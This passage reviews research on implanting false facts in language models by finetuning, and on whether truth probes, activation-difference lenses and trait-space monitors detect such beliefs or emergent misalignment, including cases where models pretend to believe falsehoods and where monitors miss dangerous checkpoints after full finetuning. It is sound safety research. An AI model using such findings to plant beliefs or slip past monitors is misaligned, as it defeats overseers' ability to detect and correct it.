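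The result also depended on the format of the claims. When Slocum and colleagues wrote them as answers in an ordinary conversation, the implanted belief rate was more moderate. The rate for the unedited model was also high in this format, so the probes may have worked less well on conversations.

The experiment shows that LoRA can change a model enough that an ordinary truth probe classifies a false claim as true and the true one as false. Slocum and colleagues didn't repeat it with full finetuning, so we don't know whether the rates would differ with that method.

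### Readings before and after training

A probe's reading after finetuning means little without one from before, and a smaller set of experiments provides both for three of the implausible claims that Wang and colleagues used. The researcher implanted these claims with LoRA at rank 64 in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The truth probe used the difference between average activations at the middle layer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its mean accuracy was 93.5% on datasets it had not been trained on.

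The table gives the probe's output for each implanted claim, where 1 means true.

| Implanted claim | 3B before | 3B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake-baking advice | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

All six readings rose, but the high final reading for the dwarf planet claim is weak evidence that training implanted anything, because the probe already scored that claim as true before training. The reading for the cake claim rose a lot in the larger model but ended just below 0.5, so a probe with the usual threshold would still classify it as false. An auditor with only the finetuned model would not have the earlier readings and would misinterpret both results.

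The experiments also tested 40 simple statements unrelated to the implanted facts, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's average output was 0.90 for true statements and 0.02 for false ones, a gap of 0.88. After training on false facts, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. After training on two sets of ordinary dialogue, the gap was 0.88 for one and 0.89 for the other.

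Training on mathematics problems, which contained no deliberate falsehoods, also reduced the gap to 0.75. A change in the kind of text might therefore explain much of the effect, which could otherwise suggest that learning false facts damages the model's general ability to separate truth from falsehood. Refitting the probe after finetuning didn't remove the effect, so movement of the truth direction doesn't fully explain it.

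A smaller gap also doesn't show that the probe ranks true statements above false ones less reliably. After training on the arithmetic claim, the average output for true statements fell to 0.70, but the average for false ones was only 0.03. The AUROC would still be 1 if every true statement scored above every false one.

The experiment included only LoRA models, so it's impossible to tell whether full finetuning would narrow the gap more. It might, because full finetuning often causes more forgetting, but forgetting in a model's predictions may not appear in its truth direction.

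### Why a persuasive prompt passes the same test

A persuasive system prompt can also cause a truth probe to classify a false claim as true, without changing the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 such prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The prompted models had high implanted belief rates too.

This makes sense because attention carries information from the system prompt into the activation that the probe reads. The probe may be responding to whether a statement agrees with the prompt. For example, a prompt that describes a narrow victory for the Kansas amendment agrees with a statement that the amendment passed and conflicts with one that it failed.

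The probe's training examples could encourage this. Each contains a description, and the correct category is the one that fits it, so a probe could do well by detecting agreement with the surrounding text. The probe must also detect something else, because it worked on simple statements with no description to agree with. But neither kind of example separates the model's knowledge from claims in its instructions.

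The prompted and SDF models do respond differently when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues asked about the Kansas vote and told the models to answer from first principles, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

When Slocum and colleagues ran the truth probe with a skeptical instruction to ignore what the model had been told, the implanted belief rate fell further for prompted models than for SDF models. This is probably because a prompted model still has all its original knowledge in its weights and can fall back on it, while SDF changes the weights themselves and leaves the model less to recover. Running a probe in several contexts can therefore provide information that a single reading misses.

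However, a belief that changes with context isn't necessarily shallow. SDF models often abandoned an implanted fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, but the original model adopted the false claim about as easily when the search returned a detailed account supporting it. Authoritative text can override facts learned in pretraining as well as implanted ones.

### Probes trained on other implanted facts

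To search for differences that an ordinary truth probe would miss, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, again with LoRA, and collected 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained an adversarial probe at layer 15 to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact.

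Testing a probe on a new fact is essential because a linear probe can separate almost any small set of true and false statements, even if the statements in each group have nothing in common. It can do this because each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers. The probe can classify a new fact reliably only if the pattern it has learned extends beyond its training data.

The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed all the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

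Misses on events after the cutoff are less informative than the others, because the model had no earlier knowledge for the implanted claim to contradict. Slocum and colleagues had also chosen surprising real events, so the false versions often seemed more likely to the original model than the true ones. A perfect belief detector should probably classify such claims as true after SDF, so a probe's failure to flag them is weak evidence that finetuning can hide a conflict with older knowledge.

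The three events before the cutoff are stronger evidence, because the model's pretraining data contradicted those claims. But the events are fairly obscure, such as the collapse of a government in Estonia or the death of the last speaker of a language in Malaysia, so the model may never have learned the truth about them firmly.

Slocum and colleagues describe the implanted facts that the probe failed to detect as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That claim is somewhat stronger than their experiment can establish. They trained the probe on activations from one layer, using 59 facts, so a different layer or many more examples might reveal a direction that separates the two.

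The experiment does bear on one prediction from the previous section, that LoRA makes implanted beliefs easy to separate because it concentrates its changes in a few strong directions. The same method implanted all the facts in the same model, but the probe detected some and missed others. LoRA therefore doesn't always leave a difference that an adversarial probe can find.

The true implanted facts make this test hard. When Slocum and colleagues removed them, the probe detected more of the events before the cutoff, but two of those events still had substantial implanted belief rates. The probe still missed every event after the cutoff.

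These results don't show how full finetuning would perform. It might spread the change over more directions and hide more of the facts, or it might leave other differences. The adversarial results also don't apply directly to the ordinary probe test, which used a single implanted fact in a model almost nine times as large.

### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

An adversarial probe's ability to pick out an implanted claim as false does not necessarily show that the model still knows the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues treat high probe accuracy as a sign of such knowledge in a shorter account of their work, but their own analysis of the probe's direction supports a more mixed conclusion.

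They built a second adversarial probe from average activations and compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Of the 20 features that aligned with it most strongly, in either direction, some were clearly related to truth. Features that respond to conspiracy theories and to false claims about history and geography pointed towards the probe's "false" side.

A feature for impossible hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light, also pointed that way. This suggests the model may represent some implanted facts partly as "what if" stories. It's the best evidence in the analysis for something like disbelief, though the interpretation of the feature relies on reading examples that activate it.

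Other features had more to do with the synthetic documents. Features for normal, typical or cautious things pointed towards the "true" side. The documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, probably because the language model that wrote them presented the false claim as a striking discovery. A model trained on them might learn both that the claim is true and that it is surprising. The probe could then pick out the claim because it is surprising, even if the model fully believes it.

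The same quirk affected the models' behavior. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often revealed the implanted fact. A model can reveal a belief this way and still hold it.

Full finetuning on the same documents would expose the model to the same surprised tone, so this clue to an implanted fact might appear with either method. The analysis covers only one LoRA model, so it doesn't show whether full finetuning would make the clue weaker or stronger.

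### Belief and pretence

Wang and colleagues used four behavioral tests to confirm that a model believed an implanted fact. The first two are multiple-choice tests, one on details of the implanted fact and one between the implanted claim and the truth. In the third, the model answers open questions. In the fourth, it is given full descriptions of the true and false versions and must reason about which is more likely.

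A model can pass all four tests by pretending. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on versions of all four when its system prompt included an instruction to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also included an instruction to reason from first principles or a description of the truth. A perfect score therefore can't establish that a model holds a belief.

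This makes it harder to confirm independently that an implant has worked. If a probe classifies a claim as false while the model acts as though it is true, the probe may have missed a belief or correctly detected that the model is pretending.

Slocum and colleagues looked for situations where believing and pretending lead to different behavior. Their own pretending model scored well on simple questions but poorly when they told it to scrutinize its reasoning. This conflicts with the honey result, perhaps because the facts or prompts differed. They also placed models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model followed the false claim much less often than the SDF models.

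Harm is also an imperfect test because it relies on the model putting safety ahead of the role, but models sometimes give harmful answers in scenarios they recognize as fictional.

Finetuning can also teach a model to pretend that false facts are true. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations under a system prompt that labelled the facts as false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer held the false beliefs. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

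A warning without an instruction to pretend had much less effect. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that it was meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Because framing alone can determine whether any belief forms, a fair comparison between LoRA and full finetuning would need to use the same framing as well as the same facts.

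### Looking for words like "false" in activations

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried another way to distinguish belief from pretence. They checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in a model's activations while it repeats a false claim.

Sutradhar and Roger's main model combines finetuning with prompting, in a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every fact. They instead finetuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of facts, and put the relevant fact in a labelled field before each document. This was meant to teach the model to treat whatever appears in that field as part of its existing knowledge. They could then put a new false fact in the field and question the model as usual.

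An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

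To look inside the model, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into words. A model normally applies its output matrix, *U*, only to the final vector. For each earlier layer *l*, the lens has a matrix *J*ₗ that approximates how a change in that layer's activation *h*ₗ would alter the final vector. The word scores are then

$$s_l = U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

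where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and similar words appeared in these scores, including Chinese equivalents, and averaged the result over the tokens of an answer.

Unlike a truth probe, the lens doesn't need to be trained on labelled true and false statements, so it can't pick up an accidental difference between the two groups. But it can only detect doubt that shows up as one of the chosen words.

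In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. These models showed little sign of falsity for their own fact but still showed it for other false facts. The prompt-conditioned model's reading for a new false fact in the labelled field was about as low as an SDF model's for its own fact.

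This is some evidence against pretence, since a model that knowingly repeats a falsehood might be expected to show some trace of doubt. But part of the drop may be a general weakening of the signal, because the finetuned models also gave lower readings than the original model when false statements appeared in the system prompt outside the labelled field. Finetuning might also have moved the signal to where the lens no longer picks it up, since Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model and applied it unchanged. This is less likely for the ordinary SDF models, because the lens could still detect falsity in those models when tested on other false facts.

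They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate on some tests, but it also made the rate less trustworthy, because it trained the model directly on the behavior being measured. The lens reading stayed low, which is useful evidence because the reward never depended on it. A low reading could still mean that the model had learned to repeat the fact smoothly, without raising the question of whether it is true.

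Sutradhar and Roger don't specify in their description of the method whether they updated all the weights or used LoRA. They don't compare the two, so their experiment can't show whether the finetuning method affects the lens readings. The internal evidence again didn't match the behavioral evidence. When a user challenged the model's answer twice, the prompt-conditioned model gave up the false fact more often than the ordinary SDF models did, even though the lens showed almost no sign of doubt in either.

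## Does training the same material in both ways give different readings?

An appendix to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* directly compares the two methods. The researchers implanted the same three false facts in three small models, once with LoRA and once with full finetuning. Both methods left traces of the training topic in the activations, and the traces were slightly stronger after full finetuning.

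The experiment tested whether activations reveal what the training was about. It didn't include a truth probe, so it can't show whether LoRA and full finetuning made the models represent the false facts as true to the same degree. Another study compared the two methods on harmful advice instead of false facts. Both methods shifted a set of trait measurements in similar directions, but detectors calibrated on LoRA models missed about 22% of the dangerous cases after full finetuning.

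### The Activation Difference Lens

The first comparison uses the Activation Difference Lens, a method that compares the original and finetuned models on ordinary web text unrelated to the finetuning.

The researchers run 10,000 passages of this text through both models and record the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position *j*, they compute the average difference

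$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th passage. Differences that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel out in the average. What remains is a shift that finetuning adds whatever the text is about, much like the constant vector *c* that some adapters add at every token.

Next, the researchers translate the average difference into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix directly to the difference, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope gives the finetuned model a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. Because the prompt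 sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict words related to whatever the inserted vector represents. The example words can affect the result, so the researchers use three sets of them and keep only the predictions that all three share.

They then steer the finetuned model by adding a scaled copy of the average difference to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests. They use a language model to help find the largest scale at which the answers remain coherent. If the difference encodes information about the training topic, the answers should start to resemble the training documents.

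After Gemma 3 1B was trained on the false cake-baking advice, Patchscope's most probable token was "Culinary", at 0.52. The second was the Korean word for "you", at 0.40, so the output isn't always easy to interpret. When the researchers steered the same model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake-baking method.

The researchers checked token positions up to the 128th and found that later ones also revealed something about the training, though they generally held less information than the first few. Of the four depths they tested, the middle layer worked best for steering, while the decoded words became more relevant towards the last layer.

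### Guessing the training goal

To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the decoded words, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. The agent had to describe what the finetuning was for, and in some conditions it could first send a few prompts to both models. A second language model, given the true goal, graded the description from 1 to 5.

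The experiments used 33 model organisms finetuned from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had implanted false facts. The others gave harmful advice, had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, or played a game in which they hid a secret word. For comparison, some agents could chat with the original and finetuned models but had no information from their activations.

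| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad goal (grade 2 or more) | Gave a detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did better without asking any questions than the chat-only agent did with 50. The advantage also held when a weaker model, GPT-5 Chat, was the agent. It succeeded on the broad goal 97% of the time with activation differences and five prompts, compared with 12% with chat only and 50 prompts, although the researchers ran that test only once.

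These rates are for finding the topic of training, which is much easier than finding a belief. For an implanted fact, a grade of 2 required only the core topic, such as advice on baking cakes. Higher grades required specific claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The agent received a 3 for describing the training of the Gemma model above as technical culinary instruction, with recipes and thermal techniques.

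The method also works when the auditor doesn't have the exact model that finetuning started from. Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model before anyone finetunes it further. The researchers tried subtracting the activations of the pretrained model instead of the chat model, so the difference also included all the effects of chat training. Across five false facts in two models, the agent's grades didn't change significantly.

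The researchers suspected that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they computed the average difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, then reset only the component of the finetuned activations along that direction to its original value. This made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training documents. It made Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was useful only for the training documents. In Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was unclear because resetting almost any direction did some damage. The researchers think this happened because Gemma's activations had moved unusually far from the original model's.

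This explanation doesn't involve low rank. Learning the shift reduces prediction error on a narrow set of documents, so any method that reduces that error, including full finetuning, should learn it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace, which also suggests that how narrow the data is matters a great deal.

### The same false facts implanted both ways

Most of the 33 model organisms used LoRA, so the researchers checked whether full finetuning would avoid leaving the trace. They retrained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Gemma 3 1B on three false facts: the cake-baking advice, the outcome of the Kansas abortion vote, and a 12–0 vote by a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee to recommend Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS.

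The standard recipe used the same number of synthetic documents per fact as Slocum and colleagues used. The researchers then compared the decoded words and steered answers from the LoRA and fully finetuned models.

The traces were clear with both methods and slightly stronger with full finetuning. In the fully finetuned Gemma model, relevant words appeared even when the researchers decoded its activations without subtracting the original model's. An auditor with only that model might therefore have been able to identify the topic.

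This result counts against one prediction drawn from how the two methods change weights, that LoRA would leave a more uniform shift on unrelated text. Both methods left such a shift, and the one from full finetuning was at least as easy to read. A full update can evidently contain a strong constant component despite its high effective rank.

The scores measure how clearly the average difference points to the topic. They depend little on its size, because the researchers rescale the difference to a standard length before applying Patchscope or steering. Shifts of (0.3, 0.1) and (3, 1) would therefore get the same score, although the second is ten times larger. The slightly higher scores after full finetuning suggest that the shift relates more clearly to the topic, but it may not be larger.

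The size of the shift does affect the direct reading from Gemma's activations. Suppose the original activation has a length of 100 in a direction unrelated to baking. Adding a baking shift of length 5 would barely change what the activation decodes to, but a shift of length 80 probably would. So full finetuning probably produced a large shift in Gemma. But this happened in only one of the three models, and that model's activations also seemed to move unusually far in the test of overfitting.

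It's also unclear whether the two methods trained the models equally hard. The descriptions of the comparison and the training recipe don't give the learning rates, the LoRA rank, or separate belief scores for the LoRA and fully finetuned models. The researchers had a suitable score from other experiments, which averaged three behavioral tests of how far a model had accepted the false fact.

Without those details, the stronger trace has at least three possible explanations. Full finetuning may inherently leave more of a trace, its learning rate may have been higher relative to what each method needs, or it may have implanted the facts more firmly. The last two are plausible because, in the same study, training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Stopping each run at the same belief score would help separate these explanations.

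The difference between the methods may also be partly noise. A language model graded the decoded words for relevance, and its scores for the same original model varied slightly between runs. Two other language models agreed with it only moderately when they graded a larger set of words. Activation differences revealed far more relevant words than ordinary activations did under all three graders, so noise is unlikely to explain the traces themselves. But noise could affect the slight difference between the methods, which is averaged over three facts.

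### Comparing shifts in harmful traits

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison and reports more of the training settings. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. It measures harmful traits, so it doesn't show how either method affects the detection of factual beliefs.

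They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The direction for a trait, *d*ₜ, is the average activation under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging ones, rescaled to length 1. They computed these directions once, from the original model.

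During finetuning, they saved a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, every ten steps and ran 115 neutral prompts through it. If $\bar h_k$ is the average activation at checkpoint *k* and $\bar h_0$ is the average before finetuning, the shift in trait *t* is

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h_0\rVert}$$

Each checkpoint therefore has seven numbers that describe how far the model has moved along the seven trait directions.

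The comparison used each method to finetune four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The three datasets contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Each pairing of model and dataset had three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs per method. Both methods used 1,000 examples, two passes through the data and the same checkpoint schedule.

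On the two datasets of harmful advice, LoRA and full finetuning produced very similar final shifts. The cosine similarity between matching shifts had a median of 0.98 and was never below 0.91.

The two methods differed more in how much misalignment they produced. Nghiem and colleagues measured misalignment as the share of a model's answers that GPT-4o rated as misaligned, excluding refusals, code and incoherent text. After training on subtle misinformation, the rate for Qwen was 12% to 18% with LoRA and 28% to 34% with full finetuning. They call a checkpoint dangerous if its rate is above 6%. Full finetuning produced 382 dangerous checkpoints and LoRA produced 217.

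Rank may explain some of this gap, but the two methods also trained different parts of the model. The LoRA runs used rank-16 adapters on only the query and value matrices in each attention layer, while full finetuning could also change the feedforward networks. Adapters on every matrix might have come closer to full finetuning. The researchers also chose learning rates that kept each model's answers coherent, so they didn't match the methods on how much misalignment each caused.

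### What a cosine of 0.98 leaves out

The cosine of 0.98 compares two lists of seven trait measurements. The activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model, and the trait measurements leave out any change perpendicular to all seven trait directions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one trait direction and one other direction. LoRA shifts the average activation by (3, 4) and full finetuning shifts it by (3, −4). Both move it by 3 along the trait direction, so the trait measurement shows perfect agreement. Yet the cosine between the complete shifts is

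$$\frac{3\times 3 + 4\times(-4)}{5\times 5} = -0.28$$

A refitted probe could use the second direction to tell the two models apart, even though the trait measurement can't.

The seven trait directions also overlap. In every model, the directions for desirable traits have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for undesirable traits. A single shift towards less desirable behavior would therefore change several of the seven numbers together, so high agreement is easier to reach than with seven independent measurements.

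Harmless training can move a model in the same direction too. Nghiem and colleagues found that one direction explained 78.6% of the variation across 48 LoRA runs. It mostly represents lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. But in LLaMA and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems also moved the model along this direction, with a cosine of about 0.98. The mathematics models differed from those trained on bad medical advice mainly in how far they moved. A high cosine between LoRA and full finetuning in those two models could therefore reflect a general effect of finetuning that has little to do with the harmful advice.

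Another experiment separated general drift from the effect of harmful content, though only with LoRA. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. In LLaMA, the safe answers caused a shift 72% as large as the reckless ones, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The pattern across the seven traits therefore contains information that the size of the shift doesn't.

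Changing the LoRA rank also had little effect on the direction. Nghiem and colleagues trained all four models at ranks 4, 16 and 128 on three datasets and found the main direction of movement at each rank. The cosine between the directions was 0.98 for ranks 4 and 16, and 0.94 for ranks 16 and 128. Agreement was weaker in some individual runs, with cosines as low as 0.89. They used only one random seed for each combination.

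Behavior changed much more than direction did. The average rate of misaligned answers was 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128.

| Model | Misaligned answers at rank 4 | At rank 16 | At rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma | 6% | 19% | 25% |

Qwen showed no measured misalignment at rank 4 and 23% at rank 128, although its activations moved in broadly the same direction at both ranks. An auditor who looked only at the direction could miss this difference. It would likewise be a mistake to assume that two models hold an implanted belief equally firmly because finetuning moved their activations in the same direction.

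### Using a LoRA-calibrated monitor after full finetuning

Nghiem and colleagues also built monitors that predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven trait shifts. They calibrated a separate monitor for each model, using LoRA runs on four other datasets. A monitor raises an alarm if its prediction is above 6%. They tested three statistical methods: random forest and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, and ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum.

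The table shows how the monitors performed on new LoRA runs and on full finetuning runs, without any adjustment.

| Monitor | Finetuning method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | LoRA | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Random forest | Full | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Gradient boosting | LoRA | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Gradient boosting | Full | 21.5% | 2.6% | 0.923 |
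| Ridge regression | LoRA | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Ridge regression | Full | 31.2% | 2.6% | 0.922 |

After full finetuning, the monitors still ranked most of the dangerous checkpoints above the safe ones, but they missed many more of the dangerous ones. This can happen because AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, while a monitor raises an alarm only when a score crosses the threshold it was given.

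Suppose a monitor gives these predictions for two safe checkpoints and three dangerous ones, and full finetuning cuts every prediction in half:

| Checkpoint | Prediction after LoRA | Prediction after full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe A | 1% | 0.5% |
| Safe B | 3% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous C | 8% | 4% |
| Dangerous D | 10% | 5% |
| Dangerous E | 15% | 7.5% |

Every dangerous checkpoint scores higher than every safe one in both columns, so both AUROCs are 1. With a threshold of 6%, the monitor catches all three dangerous checkpoints after LoRA but only E after full finetuning. Lowering the threshold to 3% would fix this.

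The real results fit this pattern fairly well. All three monitors missed more dangerous checkpoints and raised fewer false alarms after full finetuning, as they would if their predictions had become too low. For the random forest, lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% reduced misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, with false alarms at 2.6%. However, Nghiem and colleagues chose the new threshold using the true misalignment rates of the fully finetuned models. An auditor could get those rates only by running the behavioral tests that the monitor is meant to reduce.

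The lower threshold also didn't restore the original performance. The AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.931, so the ranking of the predictions must have changed somewhat too.

Nghiem and colleagues connect the low predictions to the speed of training. The shift along the main direction built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within the first 10 with full finetuning. Speed alone can't fully explain the errors, because the monitor uses only the seven trait shifts, not the training step. If a fully finetuned model reached the same seven shifts sooner and behaved the same way, the monitor's prediction would still be correct. The relationship between the trait shifts and behavior must also have changed. Full finetuning may have produced some of the harmful behavior through changes that the seven traits don't capture.

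The miss rate varied widely between models. The random forest missed 83 dangerous checkpoints, and 30 of them were among the 39 checkpoints from Qwen trained on risky financial advice. Only one came from Mistral, across all three datasets. Another 31 came from LLaMA and Gemma trained on number sequences. That dataset had caused little misalignment with LoRA, and even with full finetuning LLaMA's final misalignment rate averaged only 9.3%, so many of those misses may have been close to the 6% line.

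Changing the model could disrupt a monitor far more than changing the finetuning method. In a separate test, a random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a LoRA-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but none in Phi-4, a model of similar size. The drop from LoRA to full finetuning is modest by comparison, perhaps because each monitor was tested on the same model it was calibrated on.

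The trait directions in these monitors are a kind of frozen probe, but a frozen truth probe's scores for factual beliefs might change by a very different amount.

### Detecting a model's wrong answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, compared the methods on ordinary factual questions, testing whether finetuning makes it easier to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. This task is closer to detecting factual beliefs than detecting harmful traits is, but it differs from detecting an implanted claim, because a model that firmly believes a false claim may give a wrong answer without any sign of uncertainty.

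Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions, which gave nine combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they used LoRA and two variants, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original weights. All adapters had rank 32 and covered the attention matrices. They also ran full finetuning once for each combination.

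Seven of the detectors use only a model's outputs, including the probabilities it assigns to its words. Some check whether the model answers consistently when asked the same question several times. Others use the probability of the answer, or the spread of the model's predictions over possible words.

With the adapters, the detectors based on consistency and answer probability generally improved, in one case by 0.14 in AUROC, even though the models became only a little more accurate. The detectors based on the spread of predictions had more mixed results. For LLaMA on a set of trivia questions, LoRA raised the AUROC of a detector based on answer probability from 0.815 to 0.866 but lowered that of one based on average uncertainty per token from 0.846 to 0.830.

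Full finetuning produced the same general pattern in all nine combinations. Each time, the share of questions the model answered correctly was within 0.4 percentage points of the best adapter's. But Hu and colleagues didn't tune the settings for a precise comparison between the methods, so small differences in detector scores wouldn't mean much.

The improvement may come more from how the models answer than from what they have learned. Among the adapter-trained models, the consistency detectors tended to do better when a model's answers varied less in length. When a model always replies with a short name, its answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Prompting the original models with examples of short answers changed the length and style of their replies, but didn't reduce the variation or improve the detectors in the same way.

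Hu and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. They did this only for the adapter-trained models. The adapters changed the activations in ways related to uncertainty, but they didn't consistently make right and wrong answers easier for a probe to separate. The output-based detectors improved more consistently in the same models. Those detectors gave similar results after full finetuning, but because the probes had not improved as consistently, this is only weak evidence about what a probe would find in the fully finetuned models.

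## Does a probe fitted on the original model still work after finetuning?

Reusing a truth probe saves an auditor from collecting and labeling statements again after every round of training, but a probe fitted on the original model often becomes less accurate after finetuning, even with LoRA. In most of the cases researchers have checked, a probe refitted on the finetuned model works about as well as the original probe did before finetuning, so the information was still in the activations but was represented differently. It's hard to tell whether LoRA or heavier training changes the representation more, because the studies of each used different models and data.

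### Moved or lost

Suppose activations have two coordinates. True statements are centred on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0), and each group spreads out evenly in all directions with a standard deviation of 1. The frozen probe reads only the first coordinate. If *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and the scores are normally distributed, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

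where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Here *d* is 2, so the AUROC is 0.92.

If finetuning rotates both groups around the origin by an angle θ, the distance between them along the first coordinate shrinks to *d* cos θ, although the groups are as far apart as before. Refitting the probe can correct for this rotation, but it doesn't help if finetuning instead moves the groups closer together.

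| Change | Centre of true statements | Centre of false statements | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Half the distance lost | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The frozen probe scores 0.76 in both of the last two rows, so we can't tell a 60° rotation from a real loss by its score alone.

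If finetuning instead shifts both groups by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change and only the threshold needs adjusting.

A refitted probe might score well even if the original information was lost, because it could be relying on a difference between true and false statements that finetuning created.

### Frozen monitors after LoRA

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well frozen probes work after routine model updates. The probes were meant to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it makes a harmful request, whether it contains personal information, whether the stakes are high, and whether a request that sounds unsafe really is. Duan fitted them at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them after twelve updates.

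Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to remove personal information from text. Duan also tested each adapter after merging it into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. The benchmark doesn't include full finetuning or truth probes.

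| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where it ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

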